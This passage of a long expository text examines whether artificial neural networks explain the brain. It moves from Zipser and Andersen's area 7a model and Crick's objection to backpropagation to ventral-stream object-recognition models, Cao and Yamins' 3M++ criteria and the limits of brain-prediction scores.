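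Andersen and Zipser inferred that area 7a turns retinal positions into head-centred ones using "the same computational algorithm discovered by back-propagation", though they did not take their network for a literal model of the brain. They also suggested that the area learns to do this, since bodies grow and adults adjust quickly to prisms that shift what they see. They thought the output units might have no counterpart in the brain, and that the result of the computation might appear only in where an eye or a finger ended up pointing.

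Later experiments did find head-centred responses in several parietal areas, according to *A Model of Self-Organizing Head-Centered Visual Responses in Primate Parietal Areas*. *Distributions of Visual Receptive Fields from Retinotopic to Craniotopic Coordinates* describes a rival model in which the output units do stand for real neurons and send signals back to the hidden units. *Characteristics of Eye-Position Gain Field Populations Determine Geometry of Visual Space* reports that gain fields have been found almost everywhere in visual cortex, including V1, V2 and V4. So a gain field alone is weak evidence that an area's function is to locate objects relative to the head.

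### Crick's objection to backpropagation

Francis Crick, who had turned to neuroscience after his work on DNA, thought that most of the new networks were "unrealistic in important respects". *The recent excitement about neural networks* (Crick, 1989) cites Zipser and Andersen's network among others. Crick's best-known complaint is about backpropagation.

Suppose a hidden unit feeds two output units, A and B, through weights of 3 and −1. On some trial A's output is too low by 2 and B's is too low by 4. More activity in the hidden unit would reduce A's error and increase B's. Backpropagation multiplies each output unit's error by the weight leading to that unit and adds the results, which gives (3 × 2) + (−1 × 4) = 2. The total is positive, so the hidden unit should have been more active, and the algorithm raises the weights from its active inputs in proportion to this total and to the slope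 of the unit's input-output curve.

If neurons learned by backpropagation, a synapse onto a neuron would have to change according to the errors of the cells that neuron connects to and the strengths of those connections. *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* (Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues, 2016) cites Crick's objection that backpropagation, taken at face value, seems to need rapid transfer of information back along the axon. Axons do carry material backwards, but orders of magnitude too slowly. A separate set of connections could carry the errors instead, but each backward connection would then need the same strength as the matching forward one, and nobody knows how the brain could keep the two equal. Stephen Grossberg named this the weight transport problem.

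*Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* (Whittington and Bogacz, 2019) describes the lack of a local error signal as historically a major criticism, because biological synapses change in response to signals available at the synapse, such as the activity of the two cells they join. Another objection is that the brain would need a source of correct answers to learn from. Andersen and Zipser replied that if the monkey looks at the light, the cells that signal eye position then give the light's location, which could serve as the correct answer.

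### Backpropagation as a search method

Zipser answered the general objection by saying that the results "do not imply that back propagation is actually used in the brain", though some analogous procedure might be. On this view, backpropagation is a way of finding weights that perform the task, and researchers compare only the finished network with the adult brain. Similarly, a computer can find the shortest route between two towns by an exhaustive search, and a driver can take the same route without having searched at all.

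The reply works only if the solution does not depend on the method used to find it. Mazzoni, Andersen and Jordan (1990), in *AR-P learning applied to a network model of cortical area 7a*, tested this by training a similar network with a reward rule. Their hidden and output units fired or stayed silent at random, with a probability p set by the total input. After each trial every connection received the same number r, between 0 and 1, which was higher the closer the answer was. Leaving out a much smaller penalty term, each weight changed by

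0.3 × r × (x − p) × y

where x is 1 if the unit fired and 0 if it did not, and y is the activity of the input. If p is 0.3, then x − p is 0.7 on the 30% of trials when the unit fires and −0.3 on the rest, which averages to zero. If the reward has nothing to do with the unit's firing, the changes therefore cancel out. If the reward averages 0.9 when the unit fires and 0.5 when it does not, the average of r × (x − p) is 0.084, and the weights from active inputs grow. Apart from r, the rule needs only information available at the connection itself.

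This network also learned the task, more erratically than with backpropagation but in comparable time, and its hidden units developed planar gain fields and large receptive fields. Weights found by either method could replace those found by the other with no appreciable loss of accuracy. Mazzoni and colleagues concluded that the hidden units' properties come from the layered architecture and the supervised training, not from backpropagation in particular. This is good evidence for the reply, but the two methods are less independent than they seem, because both change the weights in the direction that reduces the error. Backpropagation calculates that direction, and the reward rule estimates it by trial and error.

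Lillicrap and colleagues point out that learning with the reward rule also slows down badly as a network grows, because it becomes hard to tell from a single reward how much any one neuron contributed. They got round Crick's objection differently, by sending the errors back through fixed random weights. During training the forward weights came to line up with these, which made the errors useful. On handwritten digits the network made 2.1% errors, compared with 2.4% for backpropagation. Studies cited in *Spike-based alignment learning solves the weight transport problem* have since found that random feedback does poorly in deeper networks. Newer proposals, such as *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, deal with many of the other difficulties, but *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, a 2026 survey, finds that each plausible alternative usually loses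 some scalability, performance, depth or generality. Crick's objection is weaker than it was in 1989, when it was hard to see how a brain could do anything like backpropagation, but nobody has shown that the brain does.

A modeller who treats backpropagation only as a search method cannot use the network to explain how the neurons acquired their responses, or to predict how an animal will adjust to prisms and what mistakes it will make on the way. On this view, the fact that Andersen and Zipser's network learned the transformation gives little support to their suggestion that area 7a learns it too. The modeller also needs another reason why the network and the brain should have arrived at the same solution, and the usual one is that the task has few good solutions.

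The task did not require gain fields. In a book chapter on the work, Zipser says that adding a hidden layer made his network more elaborate than the task needed. If the weight from each retinal unit matches the position of its spot, a weighted sum of the retinal units roughly tracks the position of the light, and adding the eye signal gives the light's position relative to the head. This method uses no gain fields and works at least when the activity of the output units rises steadily with position. The gain fields came from the task together with the hidden layer and its units with S-shaped response curves.

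### McCloskey's objection and Seidenberg's reply

The psychologist Michael McCloskey's objection raises the question of which features of a network matter, a question that would remain even if backpropagation were perfectly plausible. In *Networks and Theories*, McCloskey (1991) argues that we should not treat networks as theories of cognition, or even as simulations of theories. Hodgkin and Huxley already had a theory of the membrane when they calculated an impulse, and they used the calculation to work out its consequences. Someone who trains a network to do what people do may have no theory of how people do it, before or after training.

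To get a theory of reading from a network that learns to read words aloud and makes human-like mistakes, a researcher has to identify which features of the network account for how people read. The exact number of units and their weights are too specific, since nobody believes that people share them. The claim that people use many simple units with adjustable connections is more credible but too general, since it would apply equally to recognising faces. Because training set the weights, the modeller may not know which features matter. McCloskey accepted that networks can help people develop theories. A researcher can study a network that reads, much as a biologist studies a fly, and can damage it or rebuild it in ways that nobody could try on a person.

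Mark Seidenberg, who had built a well-known network of this sort with James McClelland, replied in 1993. According to Goldsmith (1998), he borrowed a distinction from the linguist Noam Chomsky. A descriptive theory starts from experimental data and describes them systematically, while an explanatory theory derives the phenomena from more general principles. Seidenberg argued that networks are explanatory because their principles about units, connections and learning apply well beyond reading. On this view, critics who want each network to come with its own account of the task are asking for a descriptive theory.

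This argument has some merit. Showing that summing units with S-shaped responses develop gain fields when they learn to combine eye and retinal position explains the fields better than a list of them would. But general principles do not determine the details. The same principles produced 78% planar responses with one form of output and 36% with another, so a modeller has to know which choices made the difference before drawing conclusions about the brain. This is the problem McCloskey raised, and critics raise it again when they call modern networks opaque.

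To answer him, a modeller whose network had a high prediction score would still have to write down how the network does the task, in a form that someone could follow without running it. The modeller would then have to show that changing the features in that account impairs the network's performance or its likeness to the brain, while changing other features does not. The modeller would also need evidence that the brain has those features, ideally from an experiment whose result the account predicts.

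The 1988 network goes a fair way towards this. Its hidden units are simple enough to explain with a few lines of arithmetic. Andersen and Zipser found that it made no difference whether the eye signal was linear or squared, and Mazzoni and colleagues found that the learning rule made little difference, whereas fixing the units' biases in advance changed how background activity varied with eye position. The evidence from the brain is weaker. The recordings show that many neurons in area 7a respond as the hidden units do, but not that they do so for the same reason. Andersen and Zipser suggested that the eye signal might raise a neuron's membrane voltage and so bring it closer to firing when light arrives. Testing this would require recording from inside the cell while the eye signal and the light arrive separately and then together.

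## Object-recognition networks and the visual cortex

Recognising an object is much harder than locating a light, because the same chair casts a different image on the retina whenever it moves, turns or stands against a new background. In primates, recognition depends on the ventral visual stream. Neurons in V1, the first area in the stream, respond mostly to edges, and fairly simple formulas predict their activity well. Researchers had little success writing comparable formulas for V4 and for inferior temporal cortex (IT), at the far end of the stream. Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) got further in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* by first searching for networks that recognised objects well, then comparing those networks with neurons. Their result revived the question of whether a network can explain the brain.

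### Networks chosen for their skill at recognition

The researchers recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4 with electrodes implanted in two macaques. The monkeys held their gaze still while 5,760 pictures appeared for a tenth of a second each. Every picture showed a computer-rendered object from one of eight categories, such as boats, chairs or faces, on a randomly chosen background that gave no clue to the category. In the hardest pictures, the object's position, size and angle varied widely.

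The researchers then generated thousands of small convolutional networks with one to three layers. A list of 57 numbers specified each network, including its number of layers, the thresholds of its units and how much of the picture each unit covered. The weights were drawn at random from ranges set by these numbers, so the search looked for good designs and did not adjust individual weights, as backpropagation does. The researchers drew 2,016 networks at random, found 2,043 by searching for networks that recognized objects well, and found 1,876 by searching for networks that predicted the IT recordings well. They scored every network on both recognition and linear predictivity.

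Networks that recognised objects better also predicted IT responses better. The correlation was 0.55 among the random networks and 0.78 among those selected for recognition. The best recognisers predicted IT responses as well as the networks selected for predicting them, but selecting for neural prediction did not produce equally good recognisers.

The researchers next searched for a larger network, using pictures of entirely different objects. The resulting network had four layers and 1,250 output units, and it matched both human performance and the IT recordings on the hardest pictures. Its top layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance at the typical IT site, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. Its third layer predicted 51.7% at the typical V4 site. When they fitted the weighted sums on half of the object categories, the predictions still captured how IT distinguished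 objects in the other half.

### What the controls ruled out

IT neurons respond partly by category, so any system that sorts objects correctly might predict their responses. Yamins and colleagues tested this with ideal observers, hypothetical models that are given the right answers. A model given only each object's category has to predict the same response to every chair, whichever way it faces. Such a model predicted IT responses better than chance but much less well than the network did, and it explained almost nothing in V4.

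Earlier models of the visual system also did worse, although they too work from the picture itself. One of them, HMAX, imitates the whole ventral stream with hand-designed stages. The researchers trained it on the test pictures to give it the best chance, but it still predicted IT no better than a much simpler model of V2. Among the older models, the V2 model predicted V4 best, at 34.1%.

The comparison between layers is the most impressive control. Each layer of the network predicted IT better than the one before, while the third layer predicted V4 better than the top or bottom layer did. The middle of the network came to resemble V4, which is midway along the ventral stream, even though the recognition task constrained only the network's output and the researchers had not used the V4 recordings to build it.

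The order of the layers could still have come from the architecture, since units in later layers cover more of the picture whatever their weights are. The 2014 study does not settle this, because its closest equivalent to an untrained control is the set of 2,016 random designs. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* tests the architecture explanation directly. For most training tasks, the layer that best predicted V4 was higher than the layer that best predicted V1, but with random weights the same layer was best for both areas. So training contributes to the order. It is harder to tell how much training contributes to the scores, because even random features can be useful in a weighted sum of thousands of units. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) finds that the gap between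 trained and random networks is generally clearer when the sum is limited to a few units.

### Designing images that drive chosen neurons

In 2019 Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo used a network to control neurons in V4. According to MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test*, they showed pictures to monkeys and to the network, and matched each of 5 to 40 neurons at a time to a fitted counterpart in the network. They then used the network to generate new images meant to produce a particular response. The usual method is to keep the network's weights fixed and adjust the pixels a little at a time in whichever direction raises the predicted response. The images they generated did not look like natural objects.

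The researchers had two goals. The first was to "stretch" a neuron, driving it harder than any ordinary picture did, and on average the neurons responded about 40% more strongly to the synthetic images than to natural ones. The second was to excite one neuron while keeping its recorded neighbours quiet. This worked for most of the neurons they tried, and *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) notes that the synthetic images came closer to the goal than hundreds of naturalistic ones.

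Using a model to design images that control a neuron is a stronger test of the model than predicting the neuron's responses to ordinary photographs, because designed images can separate features that usually appear together. For example, if a neuron responds to the outline of a face, a model that relies on hair will still predict its responses to photographs well, since faces usually come with hair. But an image designed to excite that model will be full of hair and may contain no face, so the neuron will barely respond. An algorithm that tries a huge number of images and keeps the one with the highest prediction will also tend to pick images for which the model's prediction is too high, so the model must be accurate over a wide range of images to succeed. Exciting one neuron without its neighbours is harder still, because images designed with a model that had captured only what the neurons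 have in common would excite all of them.

In the same experiment, the model's predictions were nearly 90% accurate for natural images and about 54% accurate for synthetic ones. DiCarlo was careful to say only that the model is "already useful", whether or not anyone understands it.

Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, tested whether models that predict neurons' responses equally well can also control them equally well. They compared a standard network with a robust one, trained to keep its answers despite tiny, deliberate changes to the pixels. Both predicted the responses of IT neurons to photographs about equally well. The researchers then used each network to alter ten photographs, making eleven versions of each that the network predicted would weaken or strengthen a neuron's response by set amounts.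 In one monkey, the responses followed the intended steps with an average correlation of 0.855 for the robust network's pictures and 0.470 for the standard network's. In a second monkey, the correlations were 0.711 and 0.308. The standard network seemed to rely on textures such as hair and fur, and the robust one on the contours of faces. Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, reports the same pattern for ten networks and five macaques, and describes some of the features behind good predictions as "spurious".

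Researchers have also used a model to control activity in IT. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, made nearly invisible changes to photographs. One site that had fired 54 to 294 impulses a second for the original photographs averaged 514 for the altered ones, while other sites hardly changed. The model generally overestimated the size of the effects, but it correctly ranked the goals from easier to harder.

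However, all of these experiments changed only the image, so none of them shows that the image affects the neuron through the same intermediate steps in the brain as in the network.

### The requirement that a model can do the task

Cao and Yamins argue that some networks describe how the brain recognizes objects, if the description is at the right level of detail. They accept the 3M requirement but think it leaves open how abstract a part may be and what counts as a match between model and brain. Their revised rule, 3M++, adds one condition for each.

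The condition about abstraction requires what Cao and Yamins call a predictively adequate runnable abstraction. The modeller begins with a capacity, such as naming an object after a brief look, and leaves out as much of the brain's detail as possible. The resulting model must take the same kind of input as the animal and produce the right output on new examples, which rules out a table of past responses. If the model works, the omitted detail was not essential to the task, but if it fails, the modeller has left out too much.

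The requirement that a model take images as input rules out a diagram with one box for V4 and another for IT, however accurate its arrows are. It also rules out ideal observers, which need the correct answer as input. Cao and Yamins point out that the networks predicted neural responses much better than the ideal observers did, although the ideal observers performed the task perfectly. They take this as a sign that having to start from pixels is an important constraint.

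As with the nerve impulse, how much detail a model needs depends on how precisely we specify what it should explain. A model that need only match an animal's average accuracy can be cruder than one that must make the same mistakes on the same pictures. Cao and Yamins compare levels of description to those of a computer chip. The voltages in a chip vary continuously, but as long as the chip runs at a safe speed, an engineer can describe it accurately with ones and zeros. Similarly, a description using firing rates might be accurate for rapid object recognition even though it omits ion channels and individual impulses.

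Running successfully is not enough, however, because a model can get the right answers by the wrong mechanism, like Craver's slide rule. Two of Cao and Yamins's test cases fail for this reason:

- Neural networks predict the folded shape of a protein from its genetic sequence very well. But no layer of such a network corresponds to the ribosome, which assembles the protein, or to the energies that determine how it folds. The only description that would fit both the network and the cell is a single box with a sequence going in and a shape coming out, and a single box cannot run.

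- A seven-layer network can reproduce how one large neuron in the cortex turns its inputs into impulses. The neuron does not contain seven subsystems in a row, and the network's weights stand for nothing in the cell. A detailed model descended from Hodgkin and Huxley's equations passes, because its variables stand for currents and channels.

The second case shows that Cao and Yamins defend only some neural network models of the brain. The same sort of network can fail as a model of one neuron but succeed as a model of several brain areas, depending on what its units and layers are supposed to represent.

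### Treating the network as another monkey

Deciding whether a network's layers match brain areas requires a standard for a match, and Cao and Yamins take theirs from the way neuroscientists compare animals. No two monkeys have the same visual system, and neurons in one have no exact partners in another. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2025), which Cao and Yamins co-authored, cites estimates that the number of neurons in the neocortex differs between people by up to a factor of two. Anyone who talks about "the" visual cortex must therefore already have some way of translating between individuals. Transform similarity, the other condition of 3M++, requires that researchers map a model to an animal only by the kind of transform that maps one animal to another.

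For V4 and IT, researchers usually assume that the transform is linear. The response of a neuron in the target animal to a picture x is then a weighted sum of the responses of neurons in the same area of a source animal:

T(x) = a₁S₁(x) + a₂S₂(x) + … + aₙSₙ(x)

T is the target neuron, S₁ to Sₙ are the neurons of the source animal, and the a's are constants that stay the same for every picture. If one constant is 1 and the rest are 0, the target neuron has an exact partner. To map a network to the animal, we put the units of one layer in place of the source neurons:

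T(x) ≈ a₁M₁(x) + a₂M₂(x) + … + aₙMₙ(x)

Linear predictivity compares a neuron with a blend of many model units. Someone might object that such a blend is not part of any mechanism. Cao and Yamins reply that the same kind of blend makes a neuron in one monkey comparable with the neurons of another, so the relation is "as mechanistic as it can ever get" unless we build a new model for each animal.

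Researchers who use linear maps to compare networks with the brain argue that matching neurons one to one is too strict for areas that experience shapes as much as it does IT. A linear map is still fairly strict, because it cannot do the work of an extra processing stage. Suppose one source neuron fires at 1 when a vertical edge is present, another fires at 1 when a horizontal edge is present, and the target neuron fires at 1 only when both are. A weighted sum of the source neurons can give 0 for each edge alone only if both weights are 0, but then it also gives 0 for the two edges together. The available recordings are consistent with this reasoning. When compared through a linear map, V4 in one monkey is much more like V4 in another monkey than like IT in the same monkey.

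Transform similarity also changes the noise ceiling. A perfect model should predict a monkey's neurons as well as another monkey does, and no better. Cao and Yamins take the 2014 network's score in IT as a correlation of about 0.7, cite an unpublished estimate that one monkey predicts another at about 0.8, and conclude that the network explains about 87% of the variance it could. That figure looks too high, because 0.7 divided by 0.8 is 0.875, and the share of variance is the square of that, about 77%. The ceiling may also be too low, since researchers record from a tiny sample of the other monkey's neurons. Cao and Yamins accept that a complete mechanistic account would have to reach 100%, and they expect it to need features the early networks lacked, such as feedback connections.

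Cao and Yamins apply the mapping condition to a shallow network with a single, very large hidden layer. By the universal approximation theorem, such a network can approximate anything that a deep network computes, so it could meet the requirement to run. But it would need vastly more units, and it would have no successive layers to match V4 and IT. They conclude that mapping it to a brain would take a different kind of transform from the one that maps one monkey's brain to another's.

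It seems right to rule out the shallow network, but the linear formula alone does not do so. By the universal approximation theorem, a weighted sum of enough hidden units can approximate any continuous function of the picture, and the response of an IT neuron is presumably such a function. So if the layer is large enough, some weighted sum of its units will predict every neuron in IT, and another will predict every neuron in V4. The shallow network is ruled out because it lacks successive stages and because, as Cao and Yamins remark, the map should be invertible and of the same kind in both directions. IT neurons have discarded much of the detail in the picture, so weighted sums of them could not recover the activity of all the hidden units.

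Researchers have usually tested only how well networks predict brain activity, not how well brain activity predicts the networks. Thobani and colleagues tested both, comparing ordinary networks with networks trained under a penalty that makes neighbouring units respond alike, as neighbouring neurons in the cortex do. The two kinds predicted human brain scans almost equally well, but the scans predicted networks trained with a moderate penalty clearly better than ordinary ones.

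### Whether linear maps are the right ones

Cao and Yamins say that nobody has established that linear maps are the right class. Establishing this would take recordings from very many neurons, in many animals, all looking at the same pictures. They also point out that linear maps are too loose in one respect. IT contains patches where a large share of the neurons prefer faces, and a linear map need not preserve that share. Suppose one neuron fires at 1 for faces and 0 for houses, and another does the opposite. Mixing them in proportions of 0.9 to 0.1 gives a neuron that fires at 0.9 for faces and 0.1 for houses, and mixing them in proportions of 0.8 to 0.2 gives another that prefers faces. We can recover the original pair from the new one, so the two populations are equivalent by the linear standard, even though half of the neurons in the first prefer faces and all of those in the second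 do.

This looseness matters because the preferences of individual neurons do not seem to be accidental. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) compared networks trained from different random weights and found that single units in one resembled single units in another more than expected by chance. Freely mixing the units destroys that resemblance. According to *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026), more recent work has found the same kind of preferred coding in the perceptual areas of the human brain.

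Linear maps can also be too strict. Thobani and colleagues trained copies of one network from different random starting weights and treated them as a population of animals. Linear maps between the copies predicted each unit's total input well, but its output noticeably less well. The units used softplus, a smooth version of rectification that turns a total x into ln(1 + eˣ). Suppose a unit in one copy has totals of −3, 0 and 3 for three pictures, and a unit in another copy has totals of 3, 0 and −3. Multiplying one set by −1 gives the other, so the totals are linearly related. The outputs are 0.05, 0.69 and 3.05 in the first copy and 3.05, 0.69 and 0.05 in the second. A straight line that fits the first and last pictures would predict 2.40 for the middle one, but the actual output is 0.69.

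The researchers therefore undid the softplus function, applied a linear map and then reapplied softplus, which predicted one copy from another much better. They then tried an approximate version on recordings from 31 mice shown 118 stimuli. It predicted one mouse's responses from the others' better than a linear map did, and a method that matched neurons individually did worst. In human brain scans the linear map was as good as any, perhaps because each voxel averages over so many neurons that the effect of the nonlinearity disappears. The researchers suspect that the true class of maps combines a nonlinearity with limits on how freely neurons can be mixed.

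Cao and Yamins had said in advance that a different class would change only the choice of map, not the rule. That is fair, but the rule alone does not determine which networks pass. A network that passed with linear maps might fail once researchers limited how freely units may be mixed, and a network that seemed mediocre might improve once they allowed for the nonlinearity. The scores from 2014 onwards support particular networks only as far as linear maps approximate the real relation between animals. Results from people suggest that the approximation is good for brain scans, and results from mice suggest that it is worse for single neurons.

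### Whether matched activity means matched causes

Under the 3M requirement, the model's dependencies must also correspond to causal relations. In the network, the layer matched to V4 determines the activity of the layer matched to IT. Cao and Yamins say that models which satisfy 3M++ "capture real causal patterns", and *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026), which applies their rule to language models, takes the results in vision as evidence of "a true mechanistic correspondence". But the recordings only show activity in each area while an animal looks at pictures.

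Two brains could respond identically in V4 and IT to every picture even if they were wired differently. In one, V4 might drive IT, while in the other, IT might get everything it needs from an earlier area along a separate path and V4 might serve some other purpose. A network that predicted one brain's responses would predict the other's equally well, and images designed with the network would have the same effects in both. Their responses would differ only if someone intervened inside the brains. For example, silencing V4 would silence IT in the first but not affect it in the second.

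Another difficulty is that a linear mapping often doesn't specify what an intervention on a neuron corresponds to in the network. Suppose the best prediction of a V4 neuron's activity is the sum of two units, M₁ + M₂, and a unit in the next layer computes M₁ − M₂. For some picture M₁ is 3 and M₂ is 1, so the neuron's predicted activity is 4 and the next unit's activity is 2. An experimenter then lowers the neuron's activity to 3. The mapping allows us to represent this by lowering M₁ to 2, which reduces the next unit to 1, or by lowering M₂ to 0, which raises it to 3. The model therefore makes no definite prediction about the effect of the intervention. Recording more neurons would narrow the options, and a fully invertible map would leave only one. The 2014 network, however, had 1,250 output units, and the researchers had 168 recording sites in IT to match them with.

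Cao and Yamins could answer that a linear map between two monkeys' brains also leaves the effects of interventions open, yet nobody concludes that the monkeys have different mechanisms. But we have other grounds for thinking that the monkeys are alike, since they share their ancestry, their development and the layout of connections between brain areas. For a network, we have only its scores and a rough resemblance to that layout. Cao and Yamins would therefore need a further reason to expect the same causes in the network and the brain. Elsewhere they offer the contravariance principle, which holds that a hard enough task can be solved in only a few ways.

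Experiments can test whether a network's layers correspond to areas of the visual cortex. Kar and DiCarlo (2024) describe the current models of the ventral stream as mechanistic, testable and "anatomically referenced", meaning that modellers assign parts of the model to particular brain areas. If a certain layer corresponds to V4, then damaging V4 should make the inferior temporal cortex (IT) lose the responses that the network's next layers lose when that layer is damaged in the same way. When the whole area is silenced, this prediction does not depend on how model units are combined to match individual neurons, because silencing every neuron corresponds to silencing every unit. When only a few neurons are silenced, it does, and the modeller would have to fix the mapping between units and neurons before the experiment.

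## Whether a high score on brain recordings shows a shared mechanism

Researchers rarely test a network by intervening in the brain, as Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) note in *Only Brains Align with Brains*. Most claims that a network works like the brain rest instead on its score for predicting brain recordings. People conclude that, of the networks tried, the one with the highest score probably works the most like the brain. But a network can predict a neuron's activity very well while responding to something quite different in the picture than the neuron does.

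### Two features that go together in photographs

Suppose a neuron's firing rate tracks how large an object is in a picture, and a unit in a network tracks how blurred the background is. Close-up photographs tend to have both large objects and blurred backgrounds, so the two features might have a correlation of 0.9 across a large collection of photographs. The best linear prediction of the neuron's response from the unit's activity would then explain 0.9², or 81%, of the variance in that response.

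Now suppose someone makes pictures in which size and blur vary independently. The correlation falls to zero, and the unit explains none of the variance. If the researchers keep the weight of 0.9 that they fitted earlier, the variance of their prediction errors is 1 + 0.81 = 1.81. Guessing the neuron's average response every time would give an error variance of 1.

Testing the network on held-out photographs doesn't reveal the mistake, because size and blur are correlated in those too. Ranking the networks doesn't reveal it either. Another network might have a unit that tracks the object's size, but so crudely that it correlates with the neuron at 0.85. That network would score 72% and rank below the one with the wrong feature.

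A network can even contain the feature a neuron responds to and still get most of its score from another feature. *Representation Biases* describes how trained networks represent some features much more strongly than others, and warns that this could bias comparisons with brains. Suppose our network has a second unit that tracks size exactly but varies only a tenth as much as the blur unit. Predicting the neuron from this unit alone would require a weight of 10, and ridge regression penalizes large weights. With a penalty of 0.01 times the sum of the squared weights, the best weights are about 0.74 on the blur unit and 1.65 on the size unit. Because the size unit varies so little, it contributes only 0.17 to the prediction, compared with 0.74 for blur. The network now explains 87% of the variance in the neuron's responses to the photographs, but only about 5% when size and blur vary independently.

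### Very different networks with similar scores

Networks that work differently often get similar scores, which they shouldn't if the score reflected how a network works. In 2024 Colin Conwell and colleagues compared a large number of networks with human brain scans. According to Höfling and colleagues' summary of the study, networks with vastly different architectures matched the brain about equally well, and the variety of the training pictures made the most consistent difference. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict*, an earlier comparison of nine architectures, also found that they matched human visual cortex about equally well once the researchers had trained the networks and fitted them to the scans. The networks shared a deep stack of filters, each covering a small part of the picture, and this seemed to matter more than their differences.

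Different networks also tend to fall short in similar ways. *Limits to visual representational correspondence* (Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam, 2021) used representational similarity analysis to compare 14 convolutional networks with human brain scans. The best networks fully captured how lower visual areas represent real objects, but none fully captured how higher areas do. For artificial objects, the networks fell short at both levels. The results were similar across architectures and training, and adding recurrent connections (loops that feed activity back) made no difference.

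Networks with similar brain scores can organise their processing very differently. *Brain Decodes Deep Nets* (2024) compared networks that shared an architecture but were trained on different tasks, and identified which layers best predicted each voxel. In CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, the order of the intermediate layers followed the order of the visual areas. Networks trained to classify pictures or to divide them into regions did not follow this order, though their brain scores could be similar. If the order of the layers is part of the explanation, these networks are rival models.

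*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* used a different test, based on artificial pictures called model metamers, which produce nearly the same activity in some stage of a network as a natural picture does. If the network discards the same information as people do, people should recognise the metamer too. How often people recognised the metamers varied a good deal between networks, but the networks' scores on monkey recordings were fairly similar and did not reflect most of this variation.

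Networks may get such similar scores because they share the dimensions that most resemble brain activity. A dimension is a pattern of activity across many units, and a layer with thousands of units can be described by a smaller set of dimensions. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions from networks with different architectures, tasks and training pictures. Some dimensions turned up in nearly all of the networks, and these were also the ones most like human brain activity. When Chen and Bonner reduced each network to fewer than ten of these shared dimensions, its representational similarity to the brain hardly changed. So a network could get almost its whole score from what it shares with every other network, and the score would then tell us very little about what makes it different.

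If very different systems all arrive at the same few dimensions, those dimensions may well reflect something about natural pictures that any visual system, including the brain, has to pick up. That would be a real finding about vision, but it would support the whole family of networks rather than its highest-scoring member.

Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, found that networks whose activity spreads over more dimensions tend to predict new responses better, in both monkey recordings and human scans. These networks also learn new categories better. The correlation alone doesn't show whether the cortex has high-dimensional representations too, or whether a network with more varied features is easier to fit to brain responses with a weighted sum of those features, whether or not the brain uses them.

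### Putting a known network in the brain's place

Nobody knows the correct model of the brain, so nobody can check directly whether scoring would identify it. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) therefore replaced the brain with a target artificial network. They recorded the activity of its units as though they were neurons and scored six candidate networks against these recordings. One candidate had the same architecture as the target and was trained on the same pictures, but started from different random weights. If the scoring method works, that candidate should score highest.

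Three of the candidates were ordinary convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18). CORnet-S added recurrent connections, the vision transformer used attention, which lets each patch of the picture draw on other patches according to their content, and MLP-Mixer combined patches through fully connected layers. The conditions were much more favourable than in a real experiment, because the recordings had no noise and the researchers sampled 3,000 units from each layer, whereas experimenters usually record from a few hundred neurons.

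With linear predictivity, the correct architecture scored highest for most layers, but not for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. Some layers of ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections, were most similar to CORnet-S, which has them. A neuroscientist who got the same result from a brain area without recurrent connections would wrongly conclude that it had them. Even where the correct architecture scored highest, its lead was often too small to be statistically significant. Centered kernel alignment, which is closely related to representational similarity analysis, ranked the correct architecture first for every target tested, although some incorrect ones scored nearly as high.

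In practice no candidate will have exactly the brain's architecture, so researchers hope to learn something more general, such as whether the brain does something like attention. Han and colleagues tested 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers against three target networks, none of which was among the candidates. The two families' scores overlapped heavily. For ResNet34, a convolutional target, the difference between the families was not significant at six layers with linear predictivity and at seven with centered kernel alignment. A researcher's conclusion could therefore depend on which few networks she includes.

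Photographs and rendered objects separated the candidate models better than pictures of textures and noise did, even for early layers. Yet Brain-Score, an online benchmark that ranks networks by how well they predict recordings from monkeys, used textures and noise for V1 and V2. On the real recordings, trained networks of very different designs scored almost the same, with a standard deviation of 0.016 in IT and about 0.02 in V2 and V4. The exception was V1, where networks designed with known properties of V1 clearly scored highest.

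AlexNet predicted the monkey's visual cortex about as well as it predicted another AlexNet, although nobody believes it is an equally good model of both. The comparison is rough, because neurons and artificial units give different kinds of data, but it suggests that a score near the top of the range may be weak evidence that a model is close to the right one.

Defenders of these comparisons fairly reply that failing to identify the architecture is a serious fault only if the model is meant to explain the architecture. A recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of steps computes the same thing as a feedforward network with repeated layers. Confusing the two might therefore not matter to someone who wants only the sequence of transformations, but it does matter to someone who wants to know how the brain's feedback connections contribute to recognition. Han and colleagues think such questions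 need separate evidence from anatomy, as well as pictures designed to distinguish the candidate architectures. For example, a network with only local connections and one with dense connections should differ in whether widely separated parts of a picture affect each other.

### Better recognition without a better match

In 2014, networks that recognised objects better also predicted IT responses better. This correlation was an important part of the case for a shared mechanism, because it suggested that getting better at the task made networks solve it more like the brain does. If so, their predictions of IT should have kept improving as they got better at recognising objects.

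Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, tested this by training more than 600 networks under controlled conditions, varying the architecture, the number of units and the number of pictures. They scored each on recordings from V1, V2, V4 and IT, and on how well its confusions between objects matched those of primates. They then fitted a curve to each kind of score:

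neural score = 0.48 − 0.55 C^(−0.16)

behavioural score = 1 − 1.4 C^(−0.06)

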